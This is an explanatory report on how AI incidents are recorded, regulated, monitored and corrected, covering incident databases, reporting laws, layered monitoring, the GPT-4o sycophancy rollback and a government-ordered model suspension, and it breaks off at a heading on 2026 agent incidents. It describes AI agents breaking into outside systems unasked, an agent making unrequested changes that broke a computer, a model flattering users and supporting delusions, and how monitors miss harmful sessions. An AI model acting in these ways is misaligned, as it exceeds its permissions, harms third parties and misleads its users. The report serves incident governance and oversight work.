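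Some AI failures reach public records much more easily than others. When an American chatbot gives a shocking answer, the screenshot spreads online, the company apologises and several newspapers cover it. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Each applicant sees only their own refusal, and none of them can afford to sue. The lender eventually replaces the model, and nobody identifies the pattern. The harm from Vioxx was hard to detect for a similar reason, since each heart attack looked like an ordinary one.

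### One near miss in three databases

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to draft prescriptions. The system misplaces a decimal point and prescribes ten times the right dose, but a pharmacist notices before the patient takes any. A local newspaper runs a story about it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) sets out the databases' definitions, which give different results for a case like this.

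| Database | What it covers | Would it record the prescription? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system | Yes, as an incident |
| OECD monitor | Incidents, in which AI led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could | Yes, but as a hazard |
| AIAAIC repository | Sudden events that have come to public attention, did harm or could have done, and amount to a crisis, emergency, loss or disruption | Only if the editors considered the error a disruption or a crisis |

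A researcher comparing incident counts in the first two databases would find this prescription in one but not the other. If the newspaper had never heard about it, none of the three would have recorded it. Pharmacists catch mistakes every day without a journalist finding out. American pilots have had a form for reporting near misses since the 1970s, but Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

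The definitions also leave unclear how to count a repeated failure. If the same software makes the same mistake in 40 hospitals, the databases could reasonably record one incident or 40. An engineer might prefer one, because there is one fault to fix, while someone estimating the harm to patients needs all 40.

Researchers have developed several systems for classifying recorded incidents. Some sort them by cause, such as biased training data, and others by harm, such as injury or financial loss. McGregor's database offers several of these systems because reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. But nobody has applied any of them to the whole database, so it cannot be used to calculate what share of its incidents had a particular cause.

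### Why a rising count does not show rising danger

The number of cases in a database depends on three things:

recorded cases = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms recorded

If the number of recorded AI failures doubles, people may be using AI twice as much, each use may be twice as dangerous, or journalists may be covering failures twice as often. Mengesha and colleagues propose separating the first two explanations by estimating exposure and harm independently.

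The researchers start with a precise question in a fixed form: among these subjects with this opportunity for harm, how many harmful events happen in this period? In their main example, the subjects are conversations between Americans and chatbots, and the opportunity arises when the user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The harmful event is a response that encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. They compare 2024 with 2025.

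An analyst should then use the best evidence available, ideally a direct count from an authoritative source. Without one, the analyst combines partial sources or, if those are lacking too, asks experts for a plausible range. Under the framework, the analyst gives no estimate if that range spans more than a factor of 100.

Nobody had published a direct count of these conversations, so the researchers combined partial sources. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this share to their estimate of all American chatbot users, which rose from 34 million a week in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They also used OpenAI's tests of how its models respond, and estimated from them that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September,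 and 8% from October, as OpenAI introduced newer models.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with an undesirable response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share with an undesirable response | 60% | 33% | down by 44% |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
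| Matching entries in the OECD monitor, duplicates included | 8 | 77 | almost 10 times as many |

On these estimates, the number of bad responses rose by about two-thirds, even though individual conversations on this subject became considerably safer. The OECD's entries rose tenfold, so most of that increase must have had other causes, such as greater press attention, lawsuits and duplicate articles.

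Weekly figures show another change that the yearly totals do not. On the same assumptions, there were about 31,000 bad responses a week in January 2024 (34 million × 0.15% × 60%) and about 29,000 a week in December 2025 (243 million × 0.15% × 8%). The weekly number had returned to roughly its starting level, although the number of users had grown sevenfold. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a period.

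They sort problems into four groups. A problem is "escalating" if exposure and harm per use are both growing, and "mitigating" if exposure is growing but each use is becoming less harmful, as here. It is "concentrating" if fewer people are exposed but each use is becoming more harmful, and "receding" if neither is getting worse. These labels describe only the direction of change, so a mitigating problem can still be enormous, as with the four million bad responses to people in distress.

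The estimates are also rough. OpenAI measured its own models, using deliberately difficult conversations, and the researchers assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved similarly. That assumption matters more for 2025, because ChatGPT had lost market share by then. It may not hold for companion chatbots, which play a character, tend to agree with the user, and are popular with teenagers. The researchers allowed for errors of up to a factor of 2 in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates. The problem was mitigating in 59% of their simulation runs and escalating in 10%. In the other 32%, at least one of the trends was too flat to classify.

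The method works less well for deliberate attacks. Criminals don't disclose how many companies they have tried to hack with AI, and most of their failed attempts go unreported. The researchers could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams using the framework.

### Why companies keep their failures to themselves

AI companies could replace much of this guesswork with real counts. McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own cases to a network of databases, but after eight years this has mostly not happened. He blames the fear of lawsuits. A company's frank account of how its product hurt someone can help the victim's lawyer, and a court can order the company to hand it over. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar cases were pending.

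McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn the lessons into engineering requirements. This would make each company's own products safer, but other companies would not hear about the danger, just as TWA's pilots never saw United's warning about Dulles.

He advises governments to start with security incidents, because companies are already used to sharing information about software flaws. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress on 18 June 2026, takes a similar approach. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology set up a voluntary programme for reporting AI flaws and support a national flaw database, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*. A voluntary programme is easier to pass than a compulsory one, but it would do little to reduce the fear of lawsuits.

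### What the reporting laws require

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate reporting rules for high-risk systems and for the most capable general-purpose models. High-risk systems include those that sort job applicants, assess borrowers, or act as safety components in products such as lifts. The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life (Article 72) and report serious incidents to national authorities (Article 73).

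These duties were to start in August 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force that July, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In practice this postpones incident reporting too, since Article 73 covers only high-risk systems.

General-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, have had their own rules since August 2025. Article 55 requires their providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", a phrase open to interpretation. A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. The code also calls for companies to monitor their models after release, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither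 it nor Article 72 specifies how to analyse the data.

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers frontier developers, which are companies that train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 calculations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
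- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

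New York's RAISE Act originally set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the final version uses California's definition instead. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315.

Two bills in Congress would go further. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) on 25 June. It would require reports of dangerous behaviour and capabilities even if they had caused no harm. A month later, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed a broader law on frontier models, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

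| Law or bill | Who reports | What triggers a report | To whom | How fast | Maximum penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | National authorities | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
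| EU AI Act, Article 55, and code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The same harms; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
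| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents, as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
| China, cybersecurity incident rules | Operators of computer networks | Incidents that the rules class as "relatively major" or worse | Usually the provincial internet regulator | 4 hours for most operators, 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Set by other laws | 1 November 2025 |
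| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers that the Secretary of Commerce designates | Attempts to evade control, theft of weights, dangerous capabilities, some near misses | Secretary of Commerce | 7 days, or less if the danger is imminent | $2 million per day | Bill only |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers | As in California, but loss of control or access to weights counts without an injury | Department of Commerce | 72 hours; 24 hours, to the police, if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per day | Bill only |

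The Chinese rules apply to any serious network failure, whether or not it involves AI. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also require providers to report illegal content they find in their services, but this requirement is mainly a form of censorship. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, no jurisdiction outside the EU, California and New York had made AI incident reporting compulsory.

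The triggers for reporting matter more than the deadlines. If the pharmacist had missed the tenfold dose and the patient had died, the EU would require a report within ten days, provided the prescribing system counted as high-risk. California would almost certainly not require one, because a wrong dose involves no theft of model weights or loss of control, and one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. SB 53 was written for disasters on the scale of a biological weapon, and it requires almost no reporting of everyday harm from AI.

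Its penalties are also modest. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined, so a smaller frontier developer must report but faces no fine under this law if it doesn't. The maximum fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that can be fined.

California has other ways to learn about problems. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they warn the authorities about a serious danger. Members of the public can also report incidents, though the state does not have to review their reports.

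### An intrusion in which nobody is hurt

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions with tools such as a web browser. In a hypothetical case, a shop asks an agent to compare suppliers' prices. One supplier keeps its prices behind a login page, so the agent searches the web, finds a password that an employee of the supplier posted by mistake, and uses it to enter the supplier's internal system. It copies the price list and sends it to the shop. Nobody told the agent to break in, and nobody is hurt. The agent runs on a frontier model from a large developer.

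| Law or bill | Must the developer report it? |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No. A price-comparison agent is not a high-risk system, and copying a price list is not one of the listed harms |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Probably not under the Act alone. A company that signed the code would have five days to report it if the breach counted as serious |
| California, SB 53 | No, unless the agent also deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk |
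| New York, RAISE Act | The same answer as in California, from 2027 |
| China, cybersecurity incident rules | No. The supplier would have to report it if it operated in China and the breach was large enough |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Yes, within seven days, if the Secretary of Commerce had designated the developer |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, within 72 hours, if this counts as a loss of control, which the bill does not define |

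So no American law in force would clearly require a report, although the agent did something that would alarm most security staff. It could have used the same method to enter a hospital's or a power company's system. Grid operators and airlines treat near misses like this as warnings. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic did break into other companies' systems. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the governor then asked for proposals to make such events reportable.

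The answer could change if the agent broke in during a test. Moran's bill exempts behaviour that appears solely because of a test designed to provoke it, as long as the model is not in public use and the behaviour does not suggest how the model would act in public use. Suppose testers tell an agent to break into a dummy server and it breaks into a real company instead. The developer could argue that the test provoked the break-in. The government could reply that the test was designed to provoke an attack on the dummy server, and that the agent chose the real target itself. The exemption is sensible, since developers would otherwise have to report every safety test that succeeded in provoking such behaviour, but its wording would probably lead to disputes in cases like this one.

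If the shop had told the agent to break in, it would be harder to argue that anyone had lost control of the model, because it would have been following its user's instructions. The developer might still have to report under a different part of Moran's bill, which covers models that could materially help people attack important computer systems.

### Near misses and immunity in the federal bill

Unlike the laws in force, Moran's bill would require developers to report near misses in which a serious danger was likely to materialise and was avoided only by luck. For example, a model might give workable instructions for making a biological weapon to a novelist who only wants a realistic plot. No harm follows, but another user might try to build the weapon. The rule would not apply if the developer's own filter had blocked the answer.

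The bill is also meant to remove the fear of lawsuits that McGregor describes. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and governments could not use it to regulate or punish that developer, except for breaking the reporting rules. Victims could still sue using evidence from elsewhere. The protection would cover only the report and documents written solely to prepare it. Courts could still obtain a company's ordinary engineering records, so engineers might still be careful about what they write down.

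This resembles the bargain that the FAA offers pilots, but pilots get no protection for crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. Moran's bill has no such exceptions, so even a developer that had knowingly released a dangerous model could keep its report out of court. The bill also gives the reports to the Department of Commerce, which could fine developers for failing to file them, whereas NASA, which receives pilots' reports, has no power to punish them. Developers might be less candid with a department that could use their reports to show that they should have filed sooner.

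The reports would not be public, but the Secretary would have to tell congressional leaders about each one within 30 days, or within 48 hours if it described an imminent or continuing danger. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists Moran as the bill's only sponsor and records its referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

### How many reports governments have received

California has a working online portal for reports, but the page that introduces it, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* from the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), does not include the number received. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Cal OES must publish its first annual summary on 1 January 2027, and Johnson (2025) notes that it will be anonymised, so readers will not learn which models were involved. In the EU, reports about high-risk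 systems will go to national authorities, and reports about general-purpose models go to the AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues found that nobody has a duty to combine or publish these reports.

California's first summary could easily show no incidents. This would be weak evidence that frontier models are safe, because an agent could break into dozens of companies without triggering a report. A high number would also be hard to interpret. The law does not require developers to disclose how much people use their models, so nobody could turn the count into a rate.

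## How developers monitor and correct AI systems in use

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers handles every request, so it has much of the usage data that governments and researchers lack. It can search sessions for problems and change how the model behaves within hours. Carmakers and drug companies could never watch their products so closely. But harmful sessions are rare, and to find them the company has to examine conversations in which people discuss their health, work and marriages.

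### One conversation under review

Suppose a man asks a chatbot how much of a certain weedkiller would kill a dog. His own dog may have just eaten some, or he may want to poison his neighbor's dog. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of automated checks that developers use, and his question could go through all of them.

1. A classifier, a small program trained to sort text into categories, scores his message for signs of danger, and another scores the chatbot's answer. These checks take a fraction of a second because he is waiting. They can block an answer before he sees it. Here they let the chatbot tell him that the weedkiller is poisonous and that he should call a vet, but they flag the session.
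2. A larger and slower model reads the whole conversation. It finds that ten minutes earlier he was complaining about his neighbour's dog barking, and it passes the session to a person.
3. An investigator at the company reads the session. She can do nothing, warn him, close his account or, if she thinks the threat is serious, contact the police.
4. Every few weeks, software searches the stored records of many sessions for patterns. It might find that questions about pets and weedkiller triple each April, and that the chatbot sometimes recommends a home remedy that makes the poisoning worse. Nobody could have seen the seasonal pattern in a single session.

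Only the fast checks can stop an answer from reaching the user. The slower review may still come in time if the man has not left his house. But an AI agent can delete files or send a payment before the review finishes, so for risky actions the developer has to rely on fast checks or make the agent wait for approval. Grid engineers faced a similar problem with falling frequency and used automatic relays to respond.

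### Finding 100 harmful sessions among 100 million

Suppose a service has 100 million sessions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A fast check that catches 99% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones would produce 99 true alerts and about 100,000 false ones each day.

A slower check then examines everything the fast check flagged. It keeps 95% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones.

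| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions | Share that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions in a day | 100 | 99,999,900 | 1 in 1 million |
| Flagged by the fast check | 99 | about 100,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Still flagged after the slower check | about 94 | about 1,000 | about 1 in 12 |

If an investigator needs five minutes for each alert, the company would need more than 1,000 people to read everything the fast check flagged. About a dozen people could read the alerts that remain after the slower check.

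Nearly all the alerts are false because the harm is so rare. If 1 session in 100 were harmful, only about 9% of the fast check's alerts would be false, compared with 99.9% here. If a developer reports its check's accuracy but not how common the harm is, readers can't work out what share of the alerts are false.

The last row of the table also assumes that the two checks make their mistakes independently. That would mean the slower check is as accurate on harmless sessions that the fast check flagged as on other harmless sessions, and likewise for harmful ones. In practice, both checks may misjudge the same sessions. For example, both could flag a novelist's poisoning scene, especially if the developer trained them on similar examples. If the slower check kept 10% of the false alerts instead of 1%, about 10,000 would remain each day and the company would need over 100 investigators.

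The two checks together miss about six harmful sessions a day, or more than 2,000 a year. Staff would have to read about 17 million random unflagged sessions to find one, so the company can't easily measure how much its checks miss in real use. The 99% figure would have to come from a test on examples the company already knew were harmful, and these may not resemble what the public sends.

### Failures that people noticed first

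People often notice failures that automated monitors miss. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents that Microsoft recorded from June 2020 to February 2024 in services such as Azure OpenAI, through which businesses use OpenAI's models. Engineers, customers and other people reported 38.3% of these incidents, compared with 13.7% of those in Microsoft's other cloud services.

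Most of these incidents were breakdowns. Among the severe ones that the researchers studied closely, 49.8% involved slow or failing services and 35.7% involved models or other resources that would not start or install properly. Only 14.5% involved bad output, such as poor answers or a content filter that let harmful text through or blocked harmless text. Software can easily detect a breakdown. For example, one of Microsoft's monitors raised an alarm if more than 4% of requests failed within an hour. But a wrong answer that arrives on time produces no error message, so users often reported these problems.

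Microsoft's AI services were also new, with nearly half still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service. About 11% of the monitors' alerts about AI services were false alarms, compared with 3.8% for other services. AI incidents took 72% longer to fix on average than other incidents. Those that people reported took longer than those that monitors detected, partly because monitors' alerts often included a link to repair instructions, which customers' complaints lacked.

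The 38.3% figure covers only one company, and several of its employees took part in the study. The company's monitors may have improved since early 2024. The figure is also weak evidence about misuse or harmful conversations. Monitors probably miss a larger share of those, because a company can define a failed request much more precisely than a harmful reply.

### Studying usage without reading every conversation

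Developers have built tools that summarise what people use their models for, because many users would object to employees reading a sample of conversations. Anthropic described one such tool, Clio, in 2024. A language model writes a short summary of each conversation, leaving out names and other private details. Software groups similar summaries, and a language model gives each group a description and a title, such as "pet owners asking about garden chemicals". The tool drops groups that contain too few users, and employees see only the titles, descriptions and sizes of the remaining groups.

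More detailed groups are more useful but reveal more about the people in them. A developer learns very little from a group called "questions about employment law," but one called "nurses at a small hospital asking how to report a surgeon" might let anyone who works there identify the nurses. Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers have recovered personal information even from data that researchers had grouped or stripped of names.

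Dropping small groups protects privacy, but it also hides rare harms. If 100 harmful sessions a day concern 80 different subjects, most will never form a group large enough to appear in the summaries. Summaries can show that a million people now use a chatbot for medical advice, which helps the developer decide what to test, but they are much less likely to reveal one person planning a poisoning.

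Governments would learn more about AI use if companies shared these data, but Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, argue that letting governments scan people's conversations would limit political freedom. They mention proposals to monitor only businesses that run autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. They also point out that Britain's statistics office already receives anonymised payment data from credit card companies, which lets it study economic activity without seeing who bought what.

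### The records an investigator needs

When an AI agent does damage, an investigator needs a detailed record of its actions. In 2024 an AI researcher asked an agent to find his desktop computer on his network and connect to it. The agent connected and then, without being asked, updated the computer's software, which left the computer unable to start. The researcher could see that the computer was broken, but he needed the agent's log to learn why.

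To reconstruct a failure like this one, an investigator would want:

- the user's instructions and any standing instructions from the developer or the company using the agent
- the version of the model, and the tools and passwords the agent could use
- every action it took with a tool, with the time and the result
- the web pages, emails and files it read, since any of these could have misled it
- any reasoning it wrote out between actions
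- the safeguards that were switched on, any recent changes to them and the name of whoever approved the changes

Without these records, the investigator may be unable to repeat the failure. A model can respond differently to the same instruction, and a web page the agent read may have changed since. The model's written reasoning is useful evidence, but it does not always match what determined the model's behaviour, so investigators should rely more on the log of actions.

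The records may also be spread among several companies. If an airline buys an AI booking agent from a software firm, which uses another company's model on a third company's servers, the airline may have no record of a failure except the customer's complaint. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in a workshop at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wanted contracts to specify in advance who must keep evidence and hand it over.

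Logs can contain medical details, passwords and business secrets, so a company has good reasons to delete them quickly. But if it deletes them after 30 days and learns of the harm on day 40, investigators will find the evidence gone, as they did after the Alaska Airlines blowout, when the cockpit recorder kept only two hours of audio. A compromise would be to delete most logs quickly but keep those of flagged sessions and of actions that are hard to undo, such as payments.

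### What practitioners told NIST

The people who monitor AI systems do not yet agree on how to do it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops that NIST's centre for AI standards held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It groups the findings into six kinds of monitoring, which a hospital could apply to an AI system that drafts prescriptions.

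| Kind of monitoring | What the hospital might check |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still suggest correct doses after an update? |
| Operational | Does it respond quickly when many doctors use it at once? |
| Human factors | Do doctors check its drafts or sign them unread? |
| Security | Can an outsider use it to obtain patients' records? |
| Compliance | Does the hospital keep the records that the law requires? |
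| Large-scale impacts | Are young doctors losing the ability to calculate doses themselves? |

Workshop participants discussed human factors more than the papers did, and security less. This may mean researchers have neglected a problem that practitioners meet every day. For example, a hospital with an accurate and secure system could still harm patients because tired doctors trust it too much.

Participants complained most about a lack of trusted standards. One said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Others did not know what to do with an unusual result, or where to report a model's bad behaviour when it was not a conventional security flaw. Companies also share little information about incidents. A developer may not know how people use its model inside another company's product, and that company may not know which AI tools its own staff use through personal accounts.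 Participants also mentioned competition, the cost of monitoring and the difficulty of hiring people who could do it.

Rao and colleagues collected these problems but did not measure them, so a hospital can't learn from their report which of the six kinds of monitoring would prevent the most harm, or how many companies already do them well.

### Adapting the emergency team to AI

On 14 May 2026, NIST held another workshop, this one on what to do after an AI system fails. More than 400 people took part, and NIST published the findings on 2 November, according to its notice, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.

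In the workshop's programme, published by NIST (2026), Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argued that the usual stages of an emergency plan still apply to AI, but that each has a weakness that agents make worse, so existing plans are not enough. To contain a criminal's program, for example, the response team disconnects the infected computer. But an agent may have permission to use the company's email, payroll and cloud storage, so disconnecting one machine might not stop it. The team has to cancel the agent's passwords and permissions, which requires a list of them.

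Federal guidance on computer security mostly concerns people who gain access they should not have. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that its incident definitions do not fit an agent that has permission to use a system and causes harm there. For example, if an agent with access to payroll pays everyone twice, nobody has gained unauthorized access, so the security team may not consider the error its responsibility.

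NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response. One part would cover attacks on AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* notes that the plan has no deadlines. The slow pace matters because, participants warned, agents may do damage faster than people can respond.

In October 2026, after AI agents had reached outside systems during tests, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary advice titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It lists ten practices, including keeping evidence, shutting down unwanted activity and checking that the containment works before restarting an agent. Its advice is mainly for companies that train or test advanced agents, but companies that use such agents may also apply it.

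### From banning a user to retraining a model

A developer that has found a problem can choose among several corrections. Faster ones usually leave more of the cause in place.

| Correction | What it does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Closes the account of someone who misuses the model | Does nothing about other users, and a mistaken ban cuts off an innocent one |
| Limit | Caps the number of requests, or removes a tool or a subject | Also restricts people with legitimate needs |
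| New standing instructions | Change how the model answers everyone, often within hours | The model may not follow them reliably |
| Rollback | Returns everyone to an earlier version | Removes the update's improvements and restores the old version's faults |
| Suspension | Makes the model unavailable | Interrupts everyone's work |
| Retraining | Changes the model itself | Can take weeks or months, and may introduce new faults |

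Some application providers already close the accounts of hackers who work for governments, according to Stein and Dunlop. Limits on use can also help when nobody has done anything wrong. Chen and colleagues describe a case in which one customer's requests overloaded a service and engineers temporarily slowed those requests.

In the study, engineers ended 15.2% of the severe incidents with a rollback and only 7.6% by changing the code, although code errors had caused 21.5%. A rollback is sensible during an emergency because restoring an old version is faster than writing and testing a new one. The engineers still have to find the error afterwards, or the next update may bring it back.

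### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it made the model too sycophantic, meaning too inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

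The update had generally done well in OpenAI's automated tests. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one, and the small group seemed to like the update. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the automated and A/B test results were good, a decision it later called wrong.

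The training and the A/B test shared a weakness because both relied on users' ratings. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it trained the model on, and it then used similar ratings to judge the result. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the ratings helped teach the model to flatter users and would also tend to favor that flattery in the test.

The update began reaching users on Thursday 24 April and had reached all of them by Friday. Over the next two days OpenAI monitored its internal data and users' feedback. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced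 much of the harm, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults.

OpenAI took about three days to recognise the problem and another two to remove the update completely. That is far faster than a drug or car recall. But at normal usage, people would have had hundreds of millions of conversations in those five days, and nobody has published a count of those who acted on bad advice.

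Users gave OpenAI both the ratings that misled it and the complaints that helped correct it. This is probably because someone who clicks a thumbs-up is judging whether one answer was pleasant, while someone who posts a disturbing conversation online has thought about how it might affect a vulnerable person. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people only if OpenAI had looked for more than approval in the first group.

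OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to invite some users to try new versions early and give direct feedback. It had explained too little about the update in its release notes, and it promised to describe even small changes in future. Without such notes, a user who notices that a chatbot has become strangely enthusiastic cannot tell whether the model has been updated or is responding to something in the conversation.

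### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, which the company had released on 9 June and wanted to keep in service. Fable 5 used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, but had extra safeguards that blocked or redirected sensitive requests about hacking, biology and chemistry.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it. The order required an export licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. It applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).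 The company said it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The suspension of Fable 5 affected customers immediately. New sessions opened with another Claude model, and sessions already using Fable 5 ended with an error, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). Software that sent requests to Fable 5 stopped working until its owners switched it to another model. A British minister said the interruption had affected customers in Britain and raised questions about the country's technological independence. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it. Suspending a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would do much more damage.

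Anthropic said the order gave no details of the danger. It understood that the government knew of a "jailbreak", a way of getting past the model's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known software flaws, and it said other public models could find them too. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the suspension disproportionate and argued that the same standard could stop every new model in the industry.

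Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government may have known things it did not disclose. The two were already in court over the Defense Department's decision in March to label the company a supply chain risk. Outsiders therefore had little basis for deciding who was right. In a car recall, by contrast, the manufacturer has to describe the defect, and other engineers can examine it.

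On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls. Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented", meaning the risk that the models would reach people who should not have them. Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day. Fable 5 returned to the company's main products after an absence of nearly three weeks, while Mythos 5 went back only to approved American organisations.

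The order affected every user because Anthropic controlled the servers. A government could use the same method to stop a model that really was dangerous. But it could also stop a safe model by mistake, so such an emergency power needs a rapid review in which the developer can see and challenge the evidence.

### Models that nobody can recall

Neither OpenAI's rollback nor the Commerce Department's order would have worked on a model whose weights were public. Some developers publish the weights as files that anyone can download. A person with a suitable computer can then run the model without sending requests to the developer, so the developer cannot check or count those sessions.

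The developer of an open model cannot take it back after release. Developers can remove the files from their own websites, but not from the computers of people who have already copied them, and those people can share the copies. After the GPT-4o rollback, Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute pointed out that OpenAI could not have done the same with an open model. A carmaker has a list of owners to contact about a recall, though about a quarter of recalled cars still go unrepaired. The publisher of an open model usually has no such list. It can release a corrected version and explain the fault, but each user has to hear about it and choose to switch.

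Some monitoring of open models is still possible. Many people use these models through companies that host them, and those companies can check sessions, close accounts and replace a faulty version. A hospital that runs a model itself can keep logs and investigate errors. But these organisations see only their own users, and when someone runs a model alone, there may be nobody monitoring its use.

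Open weights also have advantages for safety. Outside researchers can examine the model directly and may find faults that its developer missed. A hospital can keep patients' data on its own computers, and no company or government can suddenly switch off a model the hospital depends on. But the developer has to do much more of its safety work before publishing the weights, because it cannot count on correcting the copies afterwards.

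## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the response to them

AI developers mostly monitor their customers, but in 2026 several AI agents entered or misused other organisations' computer systems while the developers themselves or a government laboratory were training or testing them. Most of the affected organisations did not know until the developer told them weeks or months later.

### The main cases

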